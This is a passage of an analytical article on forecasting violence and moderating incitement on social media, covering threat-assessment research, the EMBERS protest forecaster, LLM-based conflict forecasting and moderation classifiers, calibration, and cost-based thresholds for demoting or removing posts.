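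Direct threats to the target barely distinguished the violent participants from the nonviolent ones, since 83% of the violent group and 73% of the nonviolent group had made one. Leakage distinguished them much better, occurring in 61% of the violent group and 14% of the nonviolent group. (The paper's table gives 31.5% and 6.6% because it divides these counts by the whole sample.) The strongest predictors in combination were preparing an attack, a burst of activity concerning the target, and a first act of violence elsewhere. Each was associated with roughly three to four times the odds of violence.

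This is discouraging because platforms can recognise a direct threat more easily than any of those signs. But everyone in the sample had made some kind of threat, so the study cannot show how much more dangerous they were than people who had never made one. Those who became violent may also have remembered more warning signs afterwards.

An account's history may help forecast violence. *Approaching and Attacking Public Figures* (Meloy, 2011) describes four studies whose models correctly classified whether a person had approached a public figure in 76 to 83% of cases. Repeated messages, or contact with other targets, were a useful sign in all four. But these models predicted approaches rather than attacks.

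School staff can draw on more than a person's messages, and their judgements do help predict attacks. *Violence following a threat assessment* (2026) covers 2,349 cases from 166 US schools. The odds of an attack were about 20 times as high for threats classed as serious as for the rest. Even so, only 10% of all cases led to an attack and 0.3% to a serious injury. The schools were trying to prevent attacks, so these figures do not show how many would have happened without intervention.

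### The Tumbler Ridge case

OpenAI faced a similar decision about a chatbot user in June 2025. Its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned the account after human review. O'Leary (2026), a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company did not refer the account to the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports police allegations that the account holder killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026.

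OpenAI has since relaxed its criteria, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. O'Leary writes that the company would refer the same account today. The Secret Service study supports the change, since few of the attackers who threatened their eventual targets had said where or when. But with looser criteria, OpenAI will refer more people who would never have hurt anyone.

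Whether OpenAI should have acted differently in 2025 depends partly on what the user wrote and on how many other accounts looked equally alarming. O'Leary's letter does not include the number of such accounts. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia sued OpenAI in September 2026, and that the province's attorney general said the company had refused to hand over the conversations.

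Demoting an account's posts would be a poor response even to an accurate forecast that its owner will commit violence. Someone who plans to attack alone doesn't need readers. Demotion could also do harm, because fewer people would see the warning and report it. Threat assessment relies on such reports. Peterson and colleagues found that leakage was associated with previous counselling and with suicidal feelings, and suggest that it may be a cry for help. A post like that should reach someone who can intervene.

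### How EMBERS forecast unrest

Unrest is easier to forecast than individual attacks because it is more common and newspapers record it. From November 2012, a system called EMBERS issued about 40 warnings a day, mostly about protests and strikes in ten Latin American countries. A team led from Virginia Tech built it for IARPA, a US intelligence research agency.

*'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes five models that ran side by side. One searched news, tweets and Facebook event pages for phrases such as "plan to strike" in the same sentence as a future date. Another combined counts of protest-related words with exchange rates, use of the anonymity network Tor and other data. Two relied on Twitter. One of these picked up new vocabulary, and the other tracked how a cause spread from user to user. The fifth projected recent protests forward. A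 final stage removed duplicates and suppressed weak warnings.

Each warning gave a date, a city, the type of protest, the group expected to take part and a probability. Analysts at MITRE, a separate organisation, compiled a list of actual protests from newspapers. A warning that matched one of them received a score out of 4:

quality = date + location + type + group

Each part is worth up to one point, and the date loses a seventh of a point for each day of error. A warning with a date three days off, the right city and type, and the wrong group would score 4/7 + 1 + 1 + 0, or about 2.6.

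In one month's results, 69% of EMBERS's warnings matched a protest (precision), and it predicted 82% of the protests (recall), on average nearly nine days before newspapers reported them. *EMBERS at 4 years* (Muthiah, Butler and colleagues, 2016) reports that by the end of the third year, precision had risen to 87% and recall was 79%. IARPA's target was 80% for both.

The rules for matching were lenient. Under the basic rules, a warning counted if any otherwise unmatched protest took place in the same country within a week of the predicted date, and Latin America has protests every day. A warning could count even if EMBERS sent it after the protest, as long as no newspaper had reported the event yet. A fairer test compares EMBERS with a simple model that used only the rate of protests over the previous three months. EMBERS beat that model by about 0.4 quality points under the lenient rules,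 and by 1.0 when a match also had to be within 300 kilometres, so it did add information, especially about location.

Much of that information came from announcements. During Brazil's mass protests of June 2013, about 68% of the warnings came from the model that searched for planned events. EMBERS tracked the growth of the protests but missed their beginning, which followed a rise in bus fares. It also missed the scale of protests in Mexico on 1 December 2014, partly because it could not recognise the date in the hashtag #1Dmx. An attack on the suspect's brother would resemble the start of the bus-fare protests, because the murder that sets it off is not announced in advance.

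### Forecasting armed conflict

Most of the unrest that EMBERS forecast was not necessarily violent, so forecasts of armed conflict are closer to what a platform needs. Academic early-warning systems such as VIEWS make these forecasts from structured data, including records of past conflict. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) compared a simple version of this approach with two language models. The task was to predict whether deaths in a country over the next 30 days would exceed 130% of their recent level. This happened in 132 of 660 test cases, or 20%.

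Nemkova scored the methods by *F1*, which equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Always predicting a rise gives a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, so its F1 is 0.333.

| Method | Information used | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict a rise | None | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | Eleven measures of recent violence | 0.402 |
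| Llama 3.3 | Country and dates | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o | Country and dates | 0.333 |
| Llama 3.3 | The same, plus recent counts of violent events | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o | The same, plus recent counts of violent events | 0.168 |

Without the counts, the language models' predictions depended mostly on the country rather than the month. Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases from the seven countries with the least press coverage for their level of violence. GPT-4o never predicted a rise in the four countries with the most coverage, so it missed all five that occurred there. Both models date from 2024 and were given little evidence, so current models with better evidence might do much better.

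More evidence did not help at least one model, Llama 3.3, very much. In *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, Nemkova and Indukuri (2026) gave Llama detailed conflict statistics and the output of two conventional forecasting models for 310 cases in five countries. It scored 0.278 on predicting a rise in deaths over the next two weeks. The score rose to 0.379 when Llama first had to identify why it was uncertain and then follow a procedure suited to that reason, such as comparing conflicting sources. But deaths rose in 21% of these cases, so predicting a rise every time would have scored about 0.35, which is higher than the first score and only slightly lower than the second.

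### What social media adds to these forecasts

EMBERS offers the most direct test. Without social media, its recall fell by 33%, but its average lead time rose by 30%. With social media alone, recall fell by 14% and lead time by 55%. Posts therefore helped it predict protests it would otherwise have missed, but with less warning. The test covered protests rather than violence, and it used social media data from a decade ago.

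There is even less evidence on forecasting violence. The German study found that anti-refugee attacks correlated strongly with posts in the same week, but a forecaster would need to know how much posts improve a forecast based on the previous week's attacks and news. News itself does not always help. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) compared GPT-4's forecasts of monthly deaths with and without retrieved reports. The reports cut the average error from 218 deaths to 94 for Israel and from 176 to 97 for Iran, but did not improve the forecasts for Ethiopia, Sudan or Somalia.

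Thin news coverage may be part of the reason. Nemkova counted about 64 English-language articles per conflict event in Israel and 0.29 in Myanmar. Records of past violence also rely partly on news, so they are less complete in places with few reporters. Social media data could be most valuable there, but that is a guess. A platform could test it by training one model on past violence and news, and another on the same data plus the platform's own signals, such as user reports and sudden growth in local groups. It could then compare how well the two models forecast violence in later months.

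### Which forecasts a platform could use

A platform can use the risk in a place to decide how strict to be with posts from there, even if it cannot tell which posts will lead to violence. Suppose people in a city post a million times a day during riots, and 50 of those posts will contribute to violence. The classifier from the first example would catch nearly all 50 and wrongly flag about 1,000 others. About one flag in 20 would be right, compared with one in 10,000 worldwide, because dangerous posts are more common in that city. A real classifier would look for incitement rather than future violence, but it would also be more precise where incitement is more common. Missing a dangerous post also does more harm during riots, so demoting a thousand harmless posts a day for a few days might be worth it, even though demoting a million every day would not be.

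Identifying places where violence is already frequent is much easier than predicting whether violence will rise above its recent level, which is what Nemkova tested. The platform needs only the easier forecast here, and a record of recent attacks provides much of the information for it. Companies already use country risk to trigger crisis measures.

Forecasts of escalation could add to this, but most alarms would be false. When Nemkova's regression predicted a rise, it was right about 30% of the time, and it missed about 40% of the rises that occurred. Any tightening in response should therefore be mild and temporary. It should also depend on the risk of violence rather than of unrest in general, or the platform would demote people's posts whenever they planned a lawful demonstration. Muthiah and colleagues acknowledge that governments could abuse forecasts of unrest, and a government might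 also press a platform to act on them.

Even a good forecast for a country would miss the small town where the murder happened, because the country may be calm and the crowd could gather within hours. There the platform would have to rely on its ordinary classifier and on group members reporting the post.

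## Choosing what to detect and training the classifier

Platforms rarely learn which posts led to violence, so developers train the classifier on a stand-in for harm that reviewers can judge soon after a post appears. The stand-in is normally whether the post breaks the company's own written rules. Two alternatives, a United Nations test for incitement and a framework for "dangerous speech", come closer to describing what makes a post dangerous, but reviewers need more information from outside the post to apply them.

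### What counts as incitement

Meta's *Violence and Incitement* defines a threat as a statement or image that expresses an intention, a hope or a call for violence against a target. Whether a threat breaks the rule depends on how severe the violence would be and who the target is. The rule prohibits death threats against anyone and threats of serious injury against private individuals. Threats of serious injury against public figures break it only if they are credible. The rule also prohibits threats of minor violence against some targets, such as children. People may repeat a threat to condemn it or warn others. Meta normally treats remarks such as "Terrorists deserve to be killed" as not credible.

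A reviewer can apply most of this by reading the post, but for veiled threats Meta requires both a threat signal and a separate context signal. The post about the suspect's brother has at least three threat signals, because it responds to a grievance, hints at where the target lives and calls on people to go there. A context signal would be a report from the brother himself, the fact that he is a child, or local knowledge that violence could be imminent. None of these is in the text, so a text-only classifier can detect only the threat signal.

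The UN test is for courts. An international treaty obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2012), which experts adopted at a meeting of the UN human rights office in Morocco, explains incitement as statements about such groups that create "an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence" against their members. To decide whether a statement is serious enough to be a crime, a court considers six factors:

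- the social and political context
- the speaker's standing with the audience
- the speaker's intent
- the content and form of the statement
- how widely it circulated
- how likely and how imminent the harm was

Nobody has to have acted on the statement, but there must have been a reasonable probability that someone would. Recklessness is not enough.

The threshold is high because a criminal conviction is a severe penalty. A platform that waited for evidence of intent before demoting a post would demote very few posts. The test also excludes the post about the brother, unless the crowd is targeting him for his religion or ethnicity. In a ranked feed, the platform largely determines how widely a post circulates, so a post might meet the test only because the ranking spread it.

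Susan Benesch, who founded the Dangerous Speech Project, coined the term *dangerous speech* after noticing that similar rhetoric had preceded mass violence in different countries. The term means any expression that can raise the risk of its audience committing or condoning violence against members of another group. The project's practical guide considers the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary. Dangerous messages tend to share hallmarks, such as describing people as less than human, but a hallmark alone doesn't make a message dangerous. The guide rules out compiling a list of dangerous words, because the same words can be highly inflammatory or benign.

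Benesch's framework treats danger as a matter of degree, which suits demotion because a penalty can also vary in size. But like the Rabat test, the framework is mostly about groups, and the guide describes each judgement as an "educated guess". The project also prefers educating audiences to censoring speakers.

| Standard | In the text or image | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's rule | Type of threat, severity of the violence, any named target | Credibility, whether the target is a child or public figure, a report from the target, local risk |
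| Rabat test | Content and form, some evidence of intent | Context, speaker, extent, likelihood, other evidence of intent |
| Dangerous speech | Message | Audience, context, speaker, medium |

A platform already has some information from outside the post, such as how many followers the speaker has and who has reported the post, but it usually doesn't know about relevant offline events, such as a victim's funeral the next day.

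A breach of the rule is the most practical of the three to train on, because reviewers decide it every day and their decisions can serve as training labels. But the classifier then learns to predict reviewers' decisions, which may not reflect how dangerous a post is.

### The Trump post and the Odisha video

On 28 May 2020, three days after a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis, President Trump posted that "when the looting starts the shooting starts". Facebook's violence and incitement classifier was "almost 90% certain" that the post broke the rule, according to an internal analysis described in *Facebook watched as Trump ignited hate, leaked documents say* (Seitz, 2021). Zuckerberg defended leaving the post up, saying that the company had looked closely and found no breach, and that the post warned people of a plan to deploy troops. A spokesperson later said that reviewers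 had checked the post and that human review is more accurate than the classifier.

The score does not prove the reviewers wrong. Even if the classifier was well calibrated, about one in ten posts with that score would break no rule. The sentence could be a threat to shoot looters or a warning about what soldiers might do, and a better reading of the words would not show which. Trump could actually send troops, which makes the post more dangerous than the same sentence from someone else under both the Rabat test and Benesch's framework. Zuckerberg drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact, treating the post as information about what the government would do. No classifier can settle this dispute about what the rule should mean for a head of state.

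User reports of violence rose fivefold in the days after Trump's post. The analysis linked the increase to the post, but Facebook replied that it could not separate the post's effect from that of Floyd's death. Some employees suggested limiting reshares of similar posts, which would have given the company an option between removing them and doing nothing.

In the Odisha case, the post's entire caption was "Sambalpur", which gave almost no sign of the violence in the video. A Facebook user had posted footage of an April 2023 Hindu procession in Sambalpur, a town in the Indian state of Odisha. A man on a balcony throws a stone at the procession, and the crowd throws stones back amid shouts of "maro maro" ("hit" or "beat"). The video had about 2,000 views and nobody reported it. Meta removed it and referred the case to the Oversight Board, a body it had set up to review its moderation decisions.

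In the Oversight Board's *Communal Violence in Indian State of Odisha* (2023), all members accepted that Meta could remove the post but disagreed about why. The majority considered it a credible call for violence because tensions in the town were still high and similar videos were spreading. A minority considered it "depicted incitement", a record of other people's incitement. They thought Meta could remove it only because people were sharing similar videos to incite violence and nothing in the post suggested news reporting or condemnation.

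Board members disagreed more sharply over the other copies. Meta had added an identical video to a matching bank, a system that finds copies of a known item, and had set it to remove every copy worldwide regardless of the caption, including copies posted by people condemning the violence. The majority accepted this as long as the removals ended when the danger did. The minority thought it disproportionate, partly because it could leave threatened people without information, and mentioned reduced amplification among the alternatives. Meta had told the Board that only removal would be enough.

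The case suggests that developers should store a date and a place with each label. By the majority's reasoning, the video broke the rule in April 2023 but might not have done so a year later. If the training data contain only the video and the label "violating", the classifier may learn to label any footage of a riot as incitement.

### Finding enough examples

Once a company has chosen a definition, it needs examples of violent posts, which are rare in a random sample. *Cross-Platform Violence Detection on Social Media* (Chen, Beland and colleagues, 2025) introduces InViS, a public dataset of 30,000 posts. About a third come from political forums on Reddit, a third from Parler (a right-wing network with little moderation), and a third from incels.is (a misogynistic forum). The coders labelled only 243 posts as violent, and 12 of those came from Reddit. At Reddit's rate, a company would have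 to label about 830,000 random posts to collect 1,000 violent ones.

Developers therefore look where violent posts are more common, for example among posts that users have reported or that resemble known violations. Searching for posts that resemble known violations can work well. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from Bluesky, a smaller social network. They found that 2.7% of random posts broke any of Bluesky's rules, compared with 34.6% of unflagged posts that closely resembled ones Bluesky had flagged.

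Every shortcut for finding training examples misses some relevant posts. A sample of reported posts would not have included the Odisha video, and a search for similar posts will mostly find variations on what the platform already catches. It makes sense to combine several methods for training but test on a purely random sample, since only that shows how the classifier will perform on ordinary traffic.

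The sample also determines which kind of violence the classifier learns to detect. About 65% of the violent posts on Parler were political, compared with 3% on incels.is. A classifier trained on posts from incels.is might be poor at detecting threats to election officials.

### Labelling posts that divide reviewers

The InViS coders started from the World Health Organization's definition of violence and required a threat or use of force that was likely to cause harm. "I am going to kill you" counts even if the writer lives on another continent, because the threat itself can cause psychological harm. A news report of a murder doesn't count. Neither does an ordinary user's demand that the United States invade Canada, because the user can't order an invasion. Chen and colleagues note that the same post from Trump could count.

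Three coders labelled each post and the majority decided. They disagreed on only 676 posts, or 2.3%. This sounds reassuring, but when nearly every post is harmless, coders will agree on most of them even if they choose the violent ones at random. *Fleiss' kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. InViS had a kappa of 0.48, which is moderate. Any two coders agreed on about 98.5% of posts, and that kappa implies they would have agreed on about 97.1% by chance alone.

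From the same figures, we can estimate that all three coders called about 200 posts violent, two of the three called another 40 or so violent, and only one coder called about 630 more violent. For every post in the violent category, two or three others were considered violent by one trained coder but not by the other two. Many of the disputes concerned implied threats, jokes, or hypotheticals of the form "if this happens, people should do that". The coders would probably have disagreed about the post about the brother too.

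Majority voting labels those 630 posts harmless, just like posts that no coder would question. That is reasonable for a classifier that removes posts, but demotion is largely for posts that reviewers are unsure about. Developers could instead train the classifier on the share of coders who called each post violent, so that one vote out of three becomes a target of 0.33. The score would then estimate the share of reviewers who would call a post violent. More coders would help with disputed posts, especially coders who know the place. Disputes can also reveal a gap in the rule. If half of them are about hypotheticals, the company should probably add a sentence about them.

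Majumdar and colleagues got much better agreement, a kappa of 0.81 between two annotators, on whether Bluesky posts were safe. But Bluesky's rules also cover pornography, which is probably easier to recognise than a veiled threat.

### Training and testing a model

Chen and colleagues trained a simple model called *naive Bayes*, which ignores the order of words and treats each one as separate evidence:

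odds of violence = starting odds × (ratio for word 1) × (ratio for word 2) × …

Each ratio is how common a word is in violent posts divided by how common it is in other posts. In an invented example, the starting odds that a post is violent are even, "hang" has a ratio of 20, "traitors" has 15 and "the" has 1. The odds for "hang the traitors" are then 300 to 1. If "picture" has a ratio of 0.1, the odds for "hang the picture" are 2 to 1, so the model still flags it. A post saying that everyone knows where someone's brother lives might get a low score because none of its words is typical of threats. The models in the study missed many euphemisms and coded threats, as well as historical references such as guillotines.

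The test used equal numbers of violent and harmless posts, and the model classified 73.6% correctly, where guessing would give 50%. If its errors fall evenly on both kinds of post, it would wrongly flag 26.4% of harmless posts. Only 0.81% of the full dataset is violent, so about 2% of the posts it flagged there would actually be violent. The true share may be even lower, because the harmless test posts were chosen at random and most random posts have nothing to do with violence. News about murders and jokes about killing one's boss are much harder to tell from threats.

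A more accurate classifier would still perform very differently from platform to platform. This table shows what would happen with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%:

| Source | Violent posts in InViS | Prevalence | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 12 of 9,973 | 0.12% | 9% |
| incels.is | 73 of 9,936 | 0.73% | 37% |
| Parler | 158 of 10,093 | 1.56% | 56% |

Reddit's 9% could easily be 5% or 14%, because there are so few violent posts from Reddit. Demotion might be defensible on Parler but hard to justify on Reddit, even with the same classifier.

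Training data can carry over between platforms to some extent. When Chen and colleagues trained the model on YouTube comments and tested it on InViS, accuracy fell from 73.6% to 68.0%. They say this challenges the assumption that each platform needs its own training data. The result suggests that a small company could start with public data, but it would still want its own labels, because even a small loss of accuracy adds many wrong flags.

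Naive Bayes is a baseline. Developers today would more often take a language model already trained on general text and fine-tune it on labelled posts. Such a model uses word order, so it can distinguish a threat from a report of one, but it still can't identify who lives near the brother.

To use that sort of information, developers can feed the text score into a second model along with context signals, such as user reports, the poster's past violations, the surrounding thread and how fast comments are arriving. Many of these signals appear only after people have seen the post, so the platform has to score it again as they come in. The signals can also mislead the model. If a group's members have many past violations, for example, the model may learn to penalise everything they write, including appeals for calm.

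Adding context does not always help much. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, quote results for GPT-5.2 on naming which community rule, if any, a Reddit comment broke. The model was right 55.0% of the time with the comment alone and 57.7% with the most useful context. Always answering "none" would have scored 50%. Those rules covered all kinds of behaviour, though, and local context may matter more for incitement.

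### Turning the score into a probability

Training on equal numbers of violent and harmless posts makes the scores too high, because the classifier has learned as if half of all posts were violent. If the scores are accurate on the balanced data, a simple formula corrects them:

real odds = balanced odds × prevalence / (1 − prevalence)

A balanced score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1, but a platform that read it as a 90% chance of violence would greatly overestimate the risk. After correction, the probability is 12.5% on Parler, about 6% on incels.is and about 1% on Reddit.

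Real scores are rarely accurate enough to use in the formula without correction. The usual fix is to have reviewers check random posts from each range of scores and replace each score with the share of violent posts they found in its range. The platform has to repeat this when conditions change. If it calibrated the classifier in a quiet month, the scores will be too low during riots, when more of the posts that look like threats are real threats.

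A classifier can also be well calibrated on average but wrong about an unusual group of posts. Few posts come from presidents, so Facebook could hardly have known whether "almost 90%" was the right figure for Trump's.

### Keeping the classifier up to date

Developers have to retrain the classifier as language and targets change, but reviewers mostly check posts that the current version has flagged. If the new labels come only from reviewers' decisions, they will include mistaken flags but not the posts that the classifier missed. Adding some random posts helps, although few of those will risk provoking violence. Developers should also compare the old and new versions on the same recent sample and recalibrate before switching, because a score of 0.7 may not mean the same thing in both versions.

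A change in the rule can make old labels wrong. In 2023 the Oversight Board complained that the public version of Meta's rule did not mention the exception for people who condemn a threat or raise awareness of it. The rule now includes the exception, but reviewers were already applying it, so the change should not have affected many labels. If the exception had been new, Meta would have had to recheck every training example in which someone quoted a threat to condemn it.

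*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a way to avoid retraining after such policy changes. Its system, CaseLaw, finds past cases similar to a new post and classifies the post by a vote of their labels. When the policy changes, moderators edit the library of cases, though someone still has to relabel the cases in it. The test data contain 50,000 posts, of which 10,000 changed label with the policy.

### Language models that read the policy

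A company can also give a language model the written policy and the post, and have it return a label. When the rule changes, the company only has to edit the policy. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models for this purpose, in October 2025. Anyone can download and run them. In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for them with *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

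OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) gives the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model an accuracy of 46.3% on an internal test, slightly above the 43.2% of GPT-5 with reasoning. This figure understates its accuracy on individual policies, because an answer counted only if the model was right about several policies at once. A model that was right 86% of the time on each of five unrelated policies would score about 47%. But OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends the models for nuanced subjects, for risks with too few examples to train on, and for cases where speed matters less. Veiled incitement fits the first two conditions well, but speed matters when a crowd is meeting the same night.

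Majumdar and colleagues tested newer models on Bluesky posts that include images, which gpt-oss-safeguard cannot process. These are the results for the random posts, with every model using Bluesky's policy:

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky's own moderation | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 3.5 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| Llama 4 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.44 |
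| GPT-5.6 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.41 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Shieldstral | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.13 |

Bluesky's system flagged no posts wrongly but missed most violations. That may be a sensible choice for a platform that wants to avoid wrong flags, though it greatly lowers the F1 score. For mild demotions, Gemini's results would be more useful. The differences between the better models mean little, because fewer than 30 of the random posts broke a rule and a single post changes recall by about four percentage points. The comparison also does not show that language models detect threats better than a trained classifier, because Bluesky leaves threats to human moderators.

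Llama Guard and Shieldstral ranked at the bottom of the table, below the general models from which their developers made them, although both are specialised safety models. Shieldstral, released in 2026, is supposed to adapt to whatever policy it is given, as gpt-oss-safeguard does, but it flagged about a third of all random posts. It looked almost as good as the others on a set made up mostly of violations, so a company choosing a model should insist on a test that includes ordinary posts.

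#### Adding past decisions

A model can also receive past decisions as examples, but the evidence on whether this helps seems contradictory. Mazzoni and Failla tested Jev, a model that takes written rules and returns probabilities directly, on Facebook's hate speech policy. With the rules alone, it chose exactly the right outcome 29.4% of the time. Adding the five most similar past decisions raised this to 51.6%. Laya, a similar model, also improved, but only to 15.5%. But Majumdar and colleagues found that the most similar examples made their models flag too much.

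The choice of examples probably explains much of the difference. Majumdar and colleagues retrieved only similar posts that Bluesky had moderated, and took their harmless examples from verified organisations' accounts. A model judging an angry joke would then be given many angry violations but no acceptable angry jokes. Mazzoni and Failla retrieved the most similar cases regardless of the moderation decision. When they did this with posts from the Bluesky benchmark, Jev's accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.7%. A library of examples for incitement should therefore include posts that looked like threats but reviewers cleared.

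Jev's probabilities need calibration as much as any other classifier's. When its confidence was at least 80%, it was right 94% of the time on the Bluesky posts, but only 76% on Facebook's hate speech rules and 68% in one of the Reddit tests.

#### Consistency

Language models are fairly consistent. In the Bluesky study, 95 to 96% of a model's decisions stayed the same when the researchers gave it more or less of the policy. Different models also usually agreed with each other, except on matters such as whether a post was rude or acceptable, where the human annotators often disagreed too. But a model can be consistent without applying the whole policy. When asked to justify their decisions on moderated posts, Gemma 4 never cited half of Bluesky's 177 rules, and Qwen 3.5 never cited 47.5%.

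How well a language model classifies content depends partly on the wording of the policy it is given. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), a model's average F1 rose from 0.68 with no policy to 0.75 with a software-drafted policy, and policies written entirely by people did best overall. Shortening the drafted policy lowered the score by one or two points in two of the four categories, apparently because it cut rare qualifications that decide borderline cases. A company that uses a language model this way should test each policy edit as carefully as it would test a retrained classifier.

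#### Cost

Checking the 4,000 Bluesky posts with Gemini cost up to $49, or about 1.2 cents a post. At that rate, a platform with a billion posts a day would pay about $12 million daily. Gemma 4, which a company can run on its own machines, handled 49 posts a minute, so a billion a day would take about 14,000 copies running at once. Meta's policies are also almost nine times as long as Bluesky's, although a platform could leave out everything except the section on violence.

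OpenAI runs smaller, faster classifiers first to decide which content its larger internal model should assess. If the first classifier sent 1% of a billion posts to Gemini, the daily cost would fall to about $120,000.

The first classifier also limits what the language model can find. If it passes on 90% of the violent posts and the language model recognises 80% of those, overall recall is 72%. The 10% that the first classifier misses will probably include many veiled threats, because small classifiers rely more on violent vocabulary, and the post about the brother has none. To catch some of these, the platform could also send the language model any post that users report or that suddenly attracts comments in a local group, regardless of its first score.

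## Turning a score into a ranking penalty

Once developers have calibrated a classifier, the platform can read its score as a probability, but it still has to decide how high the probability must be before it demotes a post. Suppose the post about the suspect's brother has a calibrated score of 0.6. Whether the platform should demote it depends on how much good a correct demotion would do and how much harm a wrong one would do.

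### Deriving the thresholds from the costs of error

Let p be the score, G the gain from demoting a post that breaks the rule, and C the cost of demoting an innocent one. The expected gain is p × G and the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. Demotion pays when the gain is larger, which happens when

p > C / (G + C)

Removal has a gain and a cost of its own. The figures below are in invented units, and leaving the post alone counts as zero:

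| | Post breaks the rule | Post is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Demote | +4 | −1 |
| Remove | +5 | −12 |

Removing a post does only slightly more good than demoting it, because demotion already hides the post from most people. A wrong removal does far more harm than a wrong demotion, because nobody can see the post and the removal may count against the author's account.

By the formula, demoting a post does more good than harm on average when its score is above 1/5, or 0.20. Removal does so above 12/17, or about 0.71, but at that score demotion still has the better average result. Removing a post instead of demoting it gains 1 more unit if the post breaks the rule and loses 11 more if it doesn't, so removal is better only above 11/12, or about 0.92. At 0.6, demoting the post about the brother gains an average of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2 units, while removing it would lose an average of 1.8.

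With these figures the platform should demote between 0.20 and 0.92, but the band moves when the costs change:

| Change | Demote above | Remove above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| A wrong demotion costs 2 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| A wrong removal costs 30 | 0.20 | 0.97 |
| A correct demotion gains only 2 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Both gains double | 0.11 | 0.85 |

Gains might double during riots, which is one reason for a platform to lower its thresholds temporarily. A weak demotion narrows the band from both sides. If a correct demotion gained less than about 0.4 units, the band would disappear, and the platform would do better to choose only between removing posts and leaving them alone.

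The threshold can be as low as 0.20 because one correct demotion does as much good as four wrong ones do harm. This assumes the scores are calibrated, so that about one in five posts scoring just above the threshold breaks the platform's rule. If only 5% of the posts scored 0.20 break it, demoting 100 of them does 20 units of good and 95 units of harm.

The rule also treats every violation as equally harmful. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) uses a more general version in which posts differ in how harmful or valuable they are. The platform keeps a post only if the expected loss from keeping it is lower than the expected loss from removing it. A small chance of severe harm can then justify acting. If demoting a call to murder gained 40 units instead of 4, the threshold would drop to about 0.02.

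### Facebook's estimate that it deleted 0.6%

Few violent posts reach the certainty that removal requires. The best-known evidence comes from internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager. Her lawyers quoted them in letters to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator. CBS News' *Whistleblower's SEC complaint* made the letters public in October 2021. In one letter, the lawyers accuse the company of misleading investors about how much hate speech it removed. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part III* reproduces a passage from that letter quoting an employee's estimate that Facebook was deleting less than 5% of hate speech and "somewhere around 0.6%" of violence and incitement.

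The figure has circulated in three versions. The employee wrote of deleting posts. Slashdot's *Facebook Whistleblower Speaks* reports that CBS read out on air a 2021 study saying Facebook might "action" about 0.6%. Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021) gives the figure as a share of *views* of such content. A share of posts and a share of views can differ widely because deleting six popular posts in a thousand prevents more views than deleting six obscure ones. In all three versions, Facebook missed more than 99%.

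To make such estimates, Facebook ran its tools on a sample of posts, had moderators check the results, and extrapolated to the whole platform. Because violent posts are rare, the 0.6% figure is probably rough.

A Facebook spokesman objected that the deletion figures left out other measures, such as reducing a post's reach. The company preferred to be judged on prevalence, and Facebook (2021) put hate speech at 5 in every 10,000 views. The objection is fair, because Facebook could delete few posts and still demote many. However, the prevalence figure covers hate speech, not incitement. According to another internal document that Kissane quotes, Facebook was "likely having little (if any) impact on violence". The document appears to describe an experiment that switched off most of the protections for some users.

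The memo with the 0.6% estimate also explains why deletion achieved so little. According to it, training a classifier on 100,000 labelled posts and deleting automatically at 95% precision was "just never going to make much of a dent". SlashGear's *Facebook claims it has drastically reduced hate speech prevalence* quotes Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice-president of integrity, defending the "high threshold" for automatic removal on the grounds that a lower one would risk more mistakes. Both claims could be right. If wrong removals do serious harm, the threshold must be high, and a high threshold will miss most violent posts. That is a strong argument for doing something milder to posts with lower scores.

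Demotion may not have reached most of the posts that deletion missed. It helps with posts that score between the two thresholds, but a veiled threat that scores 0.02 falls below both. Nobody outside the company knows how the missed posts' scores were distributed. The estimate is also from early 2021, before companies could have a capable language model read the policy, so it is a poor guide to what classifiers miss today.

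### Who sets the costs

The company sets the costs in the formula by making value judgements. According to Ars Technica, insiders said Facebook's leadership worried more about removing too many posts than too few, so engineers trained classifiers to avoid false positives. The company's own surveys suggested that users would have chosen differently. Users around the world ranked wrong removals last among their concerns and wanted hate speech and violence to come first, though people who have never had a post wrongly removed may underrate the harm.

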